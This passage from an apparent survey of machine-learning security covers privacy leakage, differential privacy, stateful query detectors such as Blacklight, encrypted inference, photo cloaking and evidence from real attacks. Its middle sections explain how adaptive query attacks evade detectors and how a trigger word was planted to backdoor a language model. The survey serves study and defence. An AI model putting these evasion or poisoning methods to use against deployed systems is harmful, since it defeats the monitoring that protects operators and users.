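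When Smith and colleagues applied the original formula to defences and training methods that had not been used to fit it, its R² fell from 0.95 to 0.32. They then refitted the formula to new measurements of the original defences. On the other models, its R² was 0.60 with the standard attack and scorer, and 0.74 with the stronger attacks and the robust scorer. This extends the trade-off to more defences, though more loosely than the first study suggested, and part of the improvement depends on a scorer that may favour the theory.

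Both studies come from one group at Dartmouth College, and their main tests assume white-box access to face-recognition models. Smith and colleagues cite some independent support. In *Robust or Private?* (2019), Mejia and colleagues found that adversarial training made models more vulnerable to model inversion. In 2025, Peng and colleagues found that inversion succeeds more easily when the target's gradients point in directions the face generator can follow. That could explain why robust models are vulnerable, since their gradients tend to trace visible features such as eyes and mouths. But when the Dartmouth group used Peng and colleagues' measure to predict leakage, it explained only 8.5 percent of the variation among the models left out of the fit.

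### Memorised records and recognisable faces

Song and colleagues link leakage to memorisation, while Torp and colleagues say that memorisation does not cause it. Both claims can be true because membership inference tests whether a particular example was in the training data, whereas model inversion reconstructs features of that data.

In one experiment, Torp and colleagues shuffled the names on the training photographs, so the network had to memorise each picture separately. It learned 99.6 percent of the shuffled names but got 0.1 percent right on new pictures. Model inversion failed, which they take as evidence against the memorisation theory. But by the gap formula, an attacker who knew the shuffled names could tell members from non-members 99.75 percent of the time. Inversion's failure is also less surprising than it seems, because each name now belonged to pictures of many people, so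 there was no single face to recover.

In a second experiment, which provides stronger evidence, Torp and colleagues deleted almost 98 percent of the pixels from every training picture and still got a reconstruction rate of 59 percent, compared with 63 percent for a network of similar accuracy trained on complete pictures. The network needs only enough information to tell people apart, and the attacker's generator can presumably supply the rest of a plausible face. An office therefore cannot assume that removing pixels from training pictures will stop a model from revealing what those pixels showed.

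A defence may also make membership inference harder but training data easier to reconstruct. The penalty that Song and colleagues tested made the Yale Face model more robust on new pictures and made membership inference harder. If Torp and colleagues are right, the extra robustness could make the same faces easier to reconstruct. Song and colleagues measured only membership inference, so we can't tell from their experiment whether this happened.

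Waheed and colleagues tested whether adversarial training affected two further risks. The first was attribute inference, in which an attacker tries to infer a hidden characteristic such as race or sex. On census records, adversarial training raised the attacker's success by only about two percentage points. On face photographs, success at inferring race rose from 67 to 72 percent at one budget but was only 68 percent at a larger one, while success at inferring sex changed little. They drew no firm conclusion, partly because the training had not made the face model very robust.

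The second risk was model extraction, where Waheed and colleagues saw signs that adversarial training helps the attacker. On the face photographs, the stolen copy agreed with the original on 88 percent of inputs at first and on nearly 100 percent as the training budget grew. Over the same range, the original became less accurate, and the share of inputs that both models got right fell from 84 to 66 percent. The researchers suggest that adversarial training may make a model's decision boundaries more predictable, but they say weak training could also explain the result.

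### Does private training weaken robustness?

Differentially private training addresses membership inference directly. In Choquette-Choo and colleagues' tests, it consistently reduced leakage, including for unusual records, but it also reduced accuracy. They could match the accuracy of undefended models only by weakening the privacy guarantee to a κ above 100, which makes it practically meaningless. The best compromise was to start from a model trained on other data and use private training only to adapt it.

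Researchers disagree about whether differentially private training makes networks more vulnerable to evasion. Tursynbek and colleagues reported in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020) that it can do so in some cases. Boenisch and colleagues also found private networks less robust in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning* (2021), and warned that badly chosen training settings can mask the gradient and make a private network appear more robust than it is. But Zhang and Bu argued in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) that, with suitable settings and pretraining on public data, a private network can be at least as robust as an ordinary one.

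The disagreement is partly about those settings. Private training shrinks any record's gradient that is longer than a limit and then adds noise in proportion to the limit. The guarantee κ depends on the ratio of noise to limit, the number of training steps and the share of records used in each, but not on the limit itself or on how far the parameters move at each step. Two laboratories can therefore train with the same κ and get networks that differ in accuracy and robustness, so a hospital would have to test the particular model it intends to use. A fair comparison of private and ordinary training would tune both networks and attack them with methods that still work when the gradient is useless.

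Waheed and colleagues found that private training's protection against poisoning also depends on conditions, in this case the number of poisoned texts. They trained a language model with three billion parameters to judge whether film reviews were positive, and planted a trigger word in some of the 67,349 training texts. With 67 poisoned texts, the trigger worked 98.9 percent of the time after ordinary training and 2.0 percent after private training with κ = 1. After private training with 673 poisoned texts, it worked 50.2 percent of the time, and with 3,367, 98.6 percent. Private training limits the influence of each text separately, so it offers little protection when thousands of texts push the model in the same direction.

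## Experiments on the privacy of the inputs users send

Private training does not protect the inputs that users send to the finished model, such as scans sent by a doctor. Some defences against evasion require the provider to store what users send, while encryption can hide inputs from the provider, including altered ones. Some people also treat a face-recognition company as the opponent and alter their own photographs so that it cannot identify them.

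### Remembering past queries

A query attack sends the target many nearly identical inputs. Any one of them may look harmless, but the series is unusual. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed a system that looks for such a series by comparing each new query with the same account's earlier ones.

The system stores 256 numbers for each picture instead of the picture itself. A small neural network computes these numbers and is trained to give similar numbers to pictures that look alike, even if someone has rotated or brightened one of them. The system finds the 50 stored queries closest to the new one and averages their distances from it. If the average falls below a threshold, the provider cancels the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training pictures would trigger an alarm if users sent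 them in random order.

The researchers measured each attack by how many accounts the provider cancelled. A standard attack that follows the decision boundary used about 14,700 queries and lost 288 accounts for each adversarial example. The researchers' best attack on their own system disguised every query with a second neural network, which changed the picture greatly but usually preserved its label. It succeeded 76 percent of the time and still lost 97 accounts on average. An attacker with one account could instead wait for old queries to expire, but if the provider kept them for 100 hours, waiting 97 times would take more than a year.

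The system cannot detect transfer attacks, so Chen and colleagues suggest combining it with a form of adversarial training.

### How Blacklight fingerprints a picture

Fake accounts are often cheap. Li, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Blacklight*, describe an attacker who simply opened a new account after each ban, so that the older system rejected 6 of the attack's 328 queries and answered the other 322. Their own system keeps one store for all accounts and rejects individual queries. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and Blacklight processes it as follows:

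1. Add a secret random number to each value, starting again from zero above 255, and sort the result into steps 50 levels wide. Most small changes disappear here.
2. Write the values in a single row and take every run of 20 neighbours, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. Apply a hash function to each run together with another secret number. A hash function turns data into a random-looking number that changes completely if any part of the data changes.
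4. Keep the 50 largest hashes as the picture's fingerprint and store it.
5. Reject the query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any earlier one.

If two queries differ by one brightness level in every value, each value has about a 1 in 50 chance of landing in a different step, so a run of 20 values stays the same with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. The fingerprints then share about 33 of their 50 hashes, and Blacklight rejects the second query. If the queries differ by three levels in every value, the probability falls to 0.94²⁰, or about 0.29, so the fingerprints share only about 15 hashes and Blacklight accepts the second query. Blacklight therefore depends on attackers making very small changes between queries, as the standard attacks do.

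Li and colleagues ran eight query attacks against classifiers for digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Blacklight detected every attack, usually within 2 to 8 queries. It flagged more than 96 percent of the queries in seven of the attacks and between 64 and 95 percent in the eighth. When flagged queries were rejected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Without Blacklight, several attacks succeeded on nearly every CIFAR-10 image after about 1,000 to 1,400 queries.

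The false-alarm rate depends on what honest users send. It was below 0.1 percent on the standard test pictures and 0.37 percent on a million pictures from ImageNet. Facebook's moderation systems handle about 300 million images a day, according to Li and colleagues, so a rate of 0.37 percent would mean about 1.1 million wrongly rejected images daily. On frames from celebrity videos, the rate was 1.74 percent after Li and colleagues removed 33,227 exact duplicates. Including the duplicates would have raised it to about 7 percent, because an exact copy has the same fingerprint as the original.

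*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives stills from security cameras as an example of harmless queries that stateful detectors may flag. A roadside camera pointed at an empty road sends almost the same picture repeatedly. At the hospital, the system would reject a scan that a doctor resends after a lost connection.

### An attack that learns from the rejections

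In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) noticed that each rejection gives the attacker information. An attacker can use the pattern of rejections to work out roughly how different two queries must be, then keep queries just far enough apart to avoid being refused. The attacker does not need to know which defence the provider uses.

They adapted six query attacks in this way and tried them on four defences, with 100 inputs per test. The table shows results for one of these attacks, by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, which estimates a gradient from random changes. PIHA is another fingerprint system for images, and IIoT-SDA protects a malware classifier. The last column gives the average number of queries in successful adaptive attacks.

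| Defence | Inputs | Success of standard attack | Success of adaptive attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Blacklight | Celebrity faces | 0% | 100% | 7,719 |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 83% | 1,646 |
| PIHA | ImageNet | 14% | 92% | 8,578 |
| PIHA | Celebrity faces | 39% | 97% | 7,205 |
| IIoT-SDA | Malware | 10% | 97% | 3,924 |

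The malware test treated a program's bytes as pixels, so a program changed to cause a misclassification might no longer run. The face results are closer to a real threat because the classifier distinguished between 307 people and the attacker chose which person it should identify.

Feng and colleagues could beat the fourth defence, Chen and colleagues' system, without the adaptive method. The standard attacks succeeded on at least 98 percent of the pictures and used between 2 and 21 accounts on average.

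Blacklight still slowed attacks. It added 640 queries to the roughly 900 that the CIFAR-10 attack in the table takes against an undefended model. But online services typically charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so the extra queries cost the attacker less than a dollar. The largest extra cost in any of the tests was about $18.

Li and colleagues had also tested attackers who knew Blacklight's settings, and none succeeded. Those attackers altered each query enough to change all of its hashes, which made the model's answers useless in the search for an adversarial example. Feng and colleagues devised a better attack that altered each query only as much as necessary. Developers of many other image defences have also tested adaptive attacks but missed a better one.

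A provider can tighten the threshold, but this flags more honest users by mistake. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, false alarms rose from 0.2 to 0.9 percent, and every attack still succeeded more than 63 percent of the time. They also considered giving random answers to suspicious queries so that the attacker learns less. An honest user who sent the same picture twice might then receive a wrong label, which in the hospital would mean a wrong diagnosis.

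*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing queries one pair at a time causes both the false alarms and the weakness to adaptive attacks. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes another approach, which uses the model's answers to flag accounts with many queries for which the two leading labels are almost equally probable, because attackers tend to work near the decision boundary. However, an attacker who has sent many such queries may already be close to success.

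### What the provider keeps about ordinary users

The provider cannot know which query will begin an attack, so these systems have to keep a record of every user's queries. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that keeping queries longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, and give this as one reason for not storing whole pictures. The 256 numbers they store instead still describe what a picture looks like, since similar pictures must receive similar numbers.

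Blacklight's hashes reveal less about users' images because nobody can simply reverse the hash function to recover them. Each fingerprint takes up at most 1.6 kilobytes, so 300 million images a day would require up to about 480 gigabytes of storage. Li and colleagues expect the provider to clear the stored fingerprints every day or two.

How long the provider keeps the fingerprints affects how well they work. In an earlier version of the Blacklight paper, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) tested an attacker who stops at each rejection and continues after the next reset, when the provider clears its stored fingerprints. The fastest attack needed 1,092 resets, which would take about three years if the provider cleared the fingerprints daily, but about six weeks if it cleared them hourly to protect users' privacy. Feng and colleagues' attack does not wait for resets, so keeping fingerprints longer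 is a poor defence against it.

Even if the store holds one-way hashes, anyone who has the secret numbers and a copy of a scan can compute its fingerprint and check whether somebody recently submitted that scan. The provider can do this, as can a thief or a court that obtains the secret numbers.

If all accounts share a store, an outsider may be able to learn about users' inputs without the secrets. Feng and colleagues describe a test for a shared store. The attacker sends a picture from one account until the provider rejects it, then sends it from another. If the provider rejects the second account's first attempt, the store is shared. In principle, an insurer with a copy of a customer's scan could submit it to a diagnostic service and learn from a rejection that someone else had sent it that day. Separate stores for each account would prevent this, but would also let attackers escape detection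 by switching accounts.

Recording the model's answers would require less data than storing users' inputs. The provider could flag accounts that send many borderline queries by keeping a count for each account and deleting the inputs. Providers might still want some record for other reasons. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that researchers have proposed storing queries to defend against model extraction.

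### Computing on inputs the server cannot read

Encrypted inference lets a server run its model on a scan without seeing the scan, and lets the client get the answer without seeing the model. One common method splits every number into two shares that each look random. If the arithmetic wraps around to zero at 1,000, the client can split a pixel value of 120 into 743, which it keeps, and 377, which it sends to the server. The shares add to 1,120, which wraps around to 120.

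Suppose the model's first layer multiplies this pixel by 3. The server triples its own share and gets 1,131, which counts as 131. The client must not learn the weight, so it sends its share under homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The server triples the encrypted share, which gives 229, and adds a random number before sending it back. The server then subtracts the same random number from its own tripled share. The two new shares still add up to 360, which is 3 × 120, but neither side can see that total.

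Additions and multiplications by known weights are fairly easy to do this way. Steps such as replacing negative numbers with zero need other cryptographic methods, which often require a lot of computation or communication. In *Cheetah* (2022), Huang, Lu and colleagues ran ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, on one picture over a simulated long-distance connection in just under 2.5 minutes, with 2.3 gigabytes of traffic. An ordinary server classifies such a picture in a fraction of a second.

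Many of these methods assume that the client follows the protocol. Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues showed in *Muse* (2021) that a client that breaks it can extract the server's model. If the client secretly adds 5 to its share of a number inside the network, the number rises by 5, and the server does not detect the change. The client can therefore feed values of its choice into the inner layers and work out their weights one layer at a time. This took 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best earlier method of extracting a model from its outputs.

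Encryption that protects patients' scans can make evasion easier if the designers trust the client too much, because the weights give the client white-box access.

Muse, which Lehmkuhl and colleagues built in response, attaches secret check values to the client's shares so that the calculation fails if the client tampers with them. After the preparatory work, it was 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than a comparable system that trusts the client. Muse checks only that the client follows the procedure, so a client can still submit an adversarial example as an ordinary input, and the server will process it correctly without being able to see it.

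The server cannot fingerprint the scan either. If the client computed the fingerprint, it could send a false one, and it would need the secret numbers that make fingerprints hard to evade. The two sides could compute the fingerprint together under encryption, but Blacklight needs 3,053 hashes for even a tiny CIFAR-10 picture. The server would also get a fingerprint it could match against known scans, which is part of what encryption was supposed to prevent. In most of these systems only the client sees the answer, so staff cannot review doubtful results.

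Defences inside the model still work when inputs are encrypted. An adversarially trained network needs about as much computation under encryption as an ordinary one of the same design. Randomised smoothing needs far more because it classifies many noisy copies of each input. At 2.5 minutes each, 100 copies would take a little over four hours if run one after another, and the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used for a certificate would take about 174 days. The server can also limit the number of queries from each account, since it can count them without reading them.

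As a compromise, the provider can run both the model and the fingerprint check inside a sealed part of a special processor, designed to keep the provider's own staff out. This is much faster than computing on encrypted data, but the user has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the sealed program must still store some information about past inputs.

### Altering one's own photographs

Some companies build face-recognition systems from photographs people have posted online. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of adversarial attacks on computer vision, lists protection from unauthorised face recognition among the beneficial uses of these attacks.

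A typical face recognition system turns each face into a list of numbers and finds the closest stored list. Suppose each list has only one number, and Ana's ordinary photographs score about 2. Before posting a photograph, she alters it slightly so that it scores 9, and the company running the system stores 9 under her name. When a camera later photographs her in the street, the new picture scores 2, and the closest stored number belongs to someone else.

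Ana computes the change on a surrogate network, as in a transfer attack. This is technically poisoning rather than evasion, because she alters the data the company collects, not the picture it later tries to identify. Someone wearing printed glasses instead alters the picture to be identified and leaves the collected data unchanged.

Two free tools made the method widely available. In *Fawkes* (2020), Shan, Wenger and colleagues reported that their tool prevented recognition at least 95 percent of the time, and more than 80 percent when the company also had some unaltered photographs of the person. It succeeded in every test against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Megvii. Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues designed *LowKey* (2021) for systems that search large collections of faces, and reported that it cut the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's services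 below 1 percent.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues replied in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). Their main argument is that Ana has to choose her alteration before she posts the photograph, but the company can keep the photograph and try every recogniser developed later. If a new network gives the altered picture a score of 2.1, the picture matches her again. Ana can use a better tool for her next photograph, but she cannot change the copy the company already has.

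They tested this argument on both tools. A company that knew nothing about the alterations could defeat them by waiting for a better recogniser. A company that wanted results sooner could run the two public tools on its own photographs and train a network to recognise people despite the changes. It could also train a detector to pick out altered photographs. By then, people had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times.

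The original success rates therefore apply only to the recognisers tested at the time. Protection for a few months might be enough for someone attending a single demonstration, but not for someone who wants to stay unidentified for years. Altering photographs could even draw attention to a person if the company looks for altered pictures.

### Who counts as the attacker

The same six researchers developed Blacklight and Fawkes. Blacklight protects a model's operator from attackers who alter pictures, while Fawkes helps people alter their own pictures to protect themselves from the operator. The mathematics of the alteration is much the same in both cases, so one cannot tell from the mathematics which side deserves help.

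A company that trains its recogniser to ignore Fawkes is using a form of adversarial training, as a hospital might to resist an intruder, so robustness research that improves the method would help both. By checking stored queries, the company could stop someone who uses the recogniser's answers to improve a disguise, but it would not detect people like Ana, who do the computation at home and never test their pictures on the company's system.

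Timing also favours attackers when a hospital publishes its model, which has to withstand attacks invented later, but it favours recognisers when a person publishes a photograph, which has to withstand recognisers built later. The hospital, unlike the person, can replace what it published.

A provider that wants to keep inputs private and also defend against query attacks has to decide how much it needs to know about its users. A hospital knows its doctors, so it could encrypt their scans and limit how many each doctor may send. A public service with anonymous accounts cannot rely on such limits, because an attacker can open more accounts. It could ask users to prove their identity, but they would then lose their anonymity even though their pictures stayed private. Running the model on each user's computer would keep the pictures private without encryption, query limits or identity checks,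 but it would also let every user read the model's parameters.

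## Recorded attacks and surveys of practitioners

Researchers carried out nearly all the successful attacks described so far, often with the target's consent. Evidence of what criminals do is harder to find, and comes from incident databases, the logs of deployed detectors and questionnaires. Most of it suggests that attackers get past trained models, but by simple means.

### Phishing pages that a detector could not place

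In July 2022, academics and industry practitioners met at Dagstuhl, a German conference centre, to discuss the security of machine learning. Several practitioners said that "real attackers guess" and saw little reason to worry about the attacks in research papers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, including staff from Meta and two security companies, examined this claim in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example or from an attacker computing gradients.

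An incident enters such a database only if somebody notices it, traces it to the model and makes it public. So the team also asked a security company for data from its phishing detector. A phishing page imitates the website of a known brand to steal passwords or other private data. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, so experts had to sort them by hand.

Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe how a phishing detector works at a large security company. It compares the look of a page with the websites of known brands and takes the highest similarity score. If the score is high, the detector treats the page as an imitation. It lets pages with a low score through because they probably have nothing to do with any of the brands. It also lets pages with a middling score through, because blocking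 them would cause too many false alarms, but queues them for analysts to inspect.

Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority of the uncertain pages were unlike anything in the training data. They attribute most of the detector's failures to natural changes that its developers could not have predicted. In a small subset of the remaining pages, phishers had used tricks that are decades old. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) reused 100 pages from this study and mention blurry logos and added background patterns. According to Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*, two members of the original team later presented 11 tactics that phishers use.

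A phishing page with a blurry logo can be an adversarial example, since the definition does not require the attacker to use gradients. It is one if the phisher blurred the logo to fool the detector, the model misclassifies the page, and the page can still steal passwords. If the phisher merely copied a poor image, the misclassification is an ordinary error. The page itself rarely shows whether the blur was deliberate.

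The sample also leaves out the most successful attacks. A page that the detector classifies as harmless with high confidence gets a low score and never joins the queue, which is the result a skilled attacker would aim for. The 9,000 pages therefore show that simple tricks and accidents are common, but not that computed attacks are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this, calling the missing evidence a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for a proof that nobody can supply. They add that real attackers may compute gradients after all.

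### Pages that must also fool people

A phishing page must get past the detector and then deceive a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people screenshots of pages that had got past the company's stricter threshold, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived almost everyone, including IT experts, but most people easily spotted others.

Yuan and colleagues ran two studies with 235 participants each and told them to look for phishing. Participants found real phishing pages that had evaded a detector easier to recognise than ordinary phishing pages, so the phishers' tricks may have lost them some victims. The researchers also altered pages themselves in four ways and kept those that fooled their own detector. Spelling mistakes made a page noticeably less convincing, but adding a strip of images, making the typed password visible or changing the background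 did not. An attacker can therefore sometimes fool the software without losing victims.

Users' reports can reveal attacks that every detector missed. In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied messages that recipients at five companies reported over ten months, after the messages had passed all the security layers. Such reports don't include messages that deceive both the software and the recipient.

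### What an attack costs

Apruzzese and colleagues think that attackers choose simple methods because they are cheap. Facebook's spam detector, one of their case studies, has four layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques. The first layers stop large-scale attacks, such as query attacks. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system combines the results of several layers and delays its response, so spammers may not know which message led to their detection, or even that a model was involved. This makes query attacks hard to run, because they rely on clear answers.

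In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, but a criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's approach.

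The team also reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning, and 78 of the 88 considered only deep learning. Three gave a cost, which covered only expenses, and none counted human labour. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defence can be worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Such a defence would fail most tests, which assume white-box access.

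The cost argument may not hold forever. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the view that the expense for a criminal lies in building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, not in optimising an adversarial example. Once somebody has built such a tool, others could use it cheaply.

### Eight cases presented as real attacks

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that includes case studies. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) examined how far such cases count as real-world attacks, which they define as attacks that happen outside academia, against the victim's wishes, and with intent to harm.

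In the version published in 2025, Raff and colleagues examine eight cases, mostly from ATLAS. They left out entries that no other source describes in detail and entries that involved only human effort, such as the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. They added some well-known papers that claim to be practical. They then checked each case for six weaknesses:

1. The attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal.
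2. The attack would not achieve what a real attacker wants.
3. Existing techniques outside machine learning would largely prevent it.
4. It took place in a purely academic setting.
5. Academics attacked a realistic or real system, but without malice.
6. A third party found the weakness and reported it to the victim, who then acted.

The table gives the weaknesses they found and adds whether the case involved an adversarial example.

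| Case | Weaknesses | Adversarial example? |
|---|---|---|
| Added text hides malware from Cylance's scanner | 6 | Yes |
| Altered emails pass Proofpoint's spam filter | 2, 6 | Yes |
| A printed patch on a hat defeats face recognition | 1, 2, 4 | Yes |
| A sound played during speech fools speaker verification | 2, 3, 4 | Yes |
| Researchers copy a translation model | 2, 4, 5 | No, model extraction |
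| A face-recognition service exposes its code and training data | 6 | No, a data leak |
| Fraudsters pass face verification at a Chinese tax office | 3 | No, impersonation |
| Google accuses Microsoft's Bing of copying search results | None | No, alleged copying |

All four adversarial examples came from academics or from third parties who reported their findings. Only in the last two cases was someone accused of acting for gain, and neither involved an adversarial example. Microsoft denied the accusation about Bing.

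The Proofpoint case comes closest to a textbook transfer attack. The spam filter left data about its classifications in the emails it processed. The attackers used these data to train a surrogate model and designed emails that evaded the real filter. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because the product had other layers that nobody had attacked.

The eight cases were hand-picked, so they cannot show how often attacks happen, but they do show that the label "real-world" needs checking. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla all faced attacks on working systems within three years. The attacks on Teslas described earlier were tests by researchers, so a company that was attacked was not necessarily the victim of a crime.

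### A tax fraud and tyres on bombers

The fraud at the Chinese tax office caused the largest known loss among the eight cases, $77 million. The office used face recognition to validate invoices. The attackers stole photographs of other people, turned them into fake moving images that responded as a live person would, and invoiced the government under the stolen identities. Raff and colleagues take these facts from a 2021 Wall Street Journal article.

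The face-recognition model may have worked correctly. The face in the fake video matched the person whose identity the fraudsters had stolen, but that person was not at the camera. A human checker might have accepted the video too. Training the recogniser to resist small changes would not have helped. Raff and colleagues suggest using fingerprints or, better, registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key.

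The tyres that Russian forces laid on parked bombers are closer to an adversarial example. The forces reportedly did this to confuse missiles that compare a camera's view with stored pictures of the target. A bomber covered in tyres is still a bomber, so the case would meet the definition if the missile used a trained model and the tyres made it fail. It would not if the missile used a fixed comparison of outlines instead of a trained model, or if the tyres had some other purpose. The reported purpose also does not establish that any missile missed because of the tyres.

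### When a robust model pays for itself

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should not build a robust model yet. They compare the expected cost of errors with and without one. Let q be the share of inputs that are attacks and a the accuracy of an ordinary model. A robust model is less accurate by z. A successful attack costs c times as much as an ordinary error. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacked inputs only as often as on others. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models cost the same when

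z = c × q × a / (1 − q + c × q).

If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, so that c = 1, this becomes z = q × a. With an accuracy of 95 percent and attacks making up 1 percent of inputs, the robust model may lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Bunzel found an average loss of 8.5 points for defended ImageNet models. A loss that large would be justified only if at least about 9 percent of inputs were attacks, which is close to the 7.1 percent in Goodfellow's example.

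The result changes if attacks do much more damage than ordinary errors. With c = 100, a loss of 8.5 points is worth accepting once about 1 input in 1,000 is an attack. In an example from Raff and colleagues, an honest customer who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster moves the money out of reach.

Their formula overstates the value of robustness because it assumes that a robust model resists every attack, and no model does. On the other hand, they assume that the extra computation for robust training is 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training, whereas the seven-step method of Mądry and colleagues takes about eight times as much.

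The formula is of little use to an organisation that does not know q. Raff and colleagues recommend picking predictions at random and checking them carefully. If 1 input in 1,000 were an attack, a random sample of 3,000 inputs would include at least one attack about 95 percent of the time. Unlike an incident database, such an audit can reveal attacks that raised no alarm, provided the checker can tell what the correct prediction was.

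Raff and colleagues also rate types of attack by how practical they are against an average company. They call white-box evasion impractical, because an attacker with that much access probably has easier ways to do harm. They rate evasion with less knowledge as realistic, although they cite tests in which imperfect knowledge cut the success rate from 100 percent to 33 percent or less. They consider leaks of training data solvable through differential privacy, which is optimistic given how much it can reduce accuracy. The ratings are their own judgement, and they make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others.

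### What practitioners say outsiders can reach

Whether an attack is practical depends largely on access. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders can do with their systems. The anonymous survey had 43 questions and ran from April to July 2023. About half the respondents had models in production. Roughly one in seven worked in health care, a similar share in cybersecurity and one in eleven in the car industry.

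A third of the respondents said outsiders could send inputs to the model and see its outputs. A quarter said outsiders had no access to the data, inputs, outputs or parameters. Only 4.1 percent described conditions that would allow white-box evasion, compared with 34.6 percent for black-box evasion.

Respondents were also asked how many queries an outsider could make, and about 19 percent did not answer. The table compares the answers with the smallest number of queries needed in 11 papers on black-box evasion.

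| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | None |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | None |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | None |

Most of the papers describe attacks that need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few organisations set a limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers can do more than they can in practice. However, an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher or absent, as it was for about 24 percent of respondents. The attack by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, which typically took about 11,500 queries, would fit within the limits of at least 17 percent. Grosse and colleagues advise against relying on a query limit when assessing a system's security, because an operator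 can change it at any time.

The low figure for white-box access may understate the danger. Nearly half the respondents said they further train other people's models on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can start from the same parameters and build a surrogate that closely resembles the target. Raff and colleagues also note that many image systems start from networks trained on ImageNet, which makes some details of those systems easy to guess.

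Many practitioners also work with smaller inputs than researchers do. More than half reported between 10 and 1,000 values per input, while a colour photograph of the usual ImageNet size has 150,528. Experiments on photographs may therefore be a poor guide to how easily someone could attack these systems.

The conditions for privacy attacks were about as common as those for black-box evasion. In 37.3 percent of cases, outsiders could send inputs and see outputs, which most membership inference attacks require. In a few of these cases, the training data were already public. The survey did not cover how closely the models fitted their training data, so these figures do not show how many models would leak information about it.

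Grosse and colleagues recruited unpaid respondents through personal contacts, social media and online communities. They estimate a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, but this assumes a random sample. People who volunteer for a survey partly about security may differ from those who ignore it. Most respondents also worked for companies based in Europe or North America.

The respondents could also report only the access they knew about, so a misconfigured server like the one in the face-recognition case would not appear in their answers. Grosse and colleagues asked them to rate how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100, but the answers clustered around 50 and were too uninformative to use. In an earlier questionnaire led by Grosse, practitioners reported evasion and poisoning attacks on their systems, so the absence of such cases from one public database does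 not mean that nobody has experienced them.

### The dispute over network intrusion detection

A network intrusion detection system monitors an organisation's traffic and raises an alarm when something looks like a break-in. Many of these systems use a model that receives a summary of each connection, including its duration and the number of packets and bytes. Researchers disagree more sharply in this field than in most others about whether evasion is practical.

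The numbers in the summary depend on each other, which makes the attack harder. Suppose a connection sends 10 packets with 5,000 bytes in total, an average of 500 per packet. An attack computed on the summary might raise the average to 600 and leave the other two numbers unchanged, but no real connection could produce that result. An attacker who pads the packets to reach an average of 600 also raises the total to 6,000, which may increase the chance of detection again.

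*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that a real attacker cannot read the gradients of a working system, and that these systems are not designed for outsiders to query. It considers blind changes, such as adding meaningless bytes or pausing between packets, the most practical attack because they require neither knowledge of the model nor queries. On this view, most defences against gradient-based attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit.

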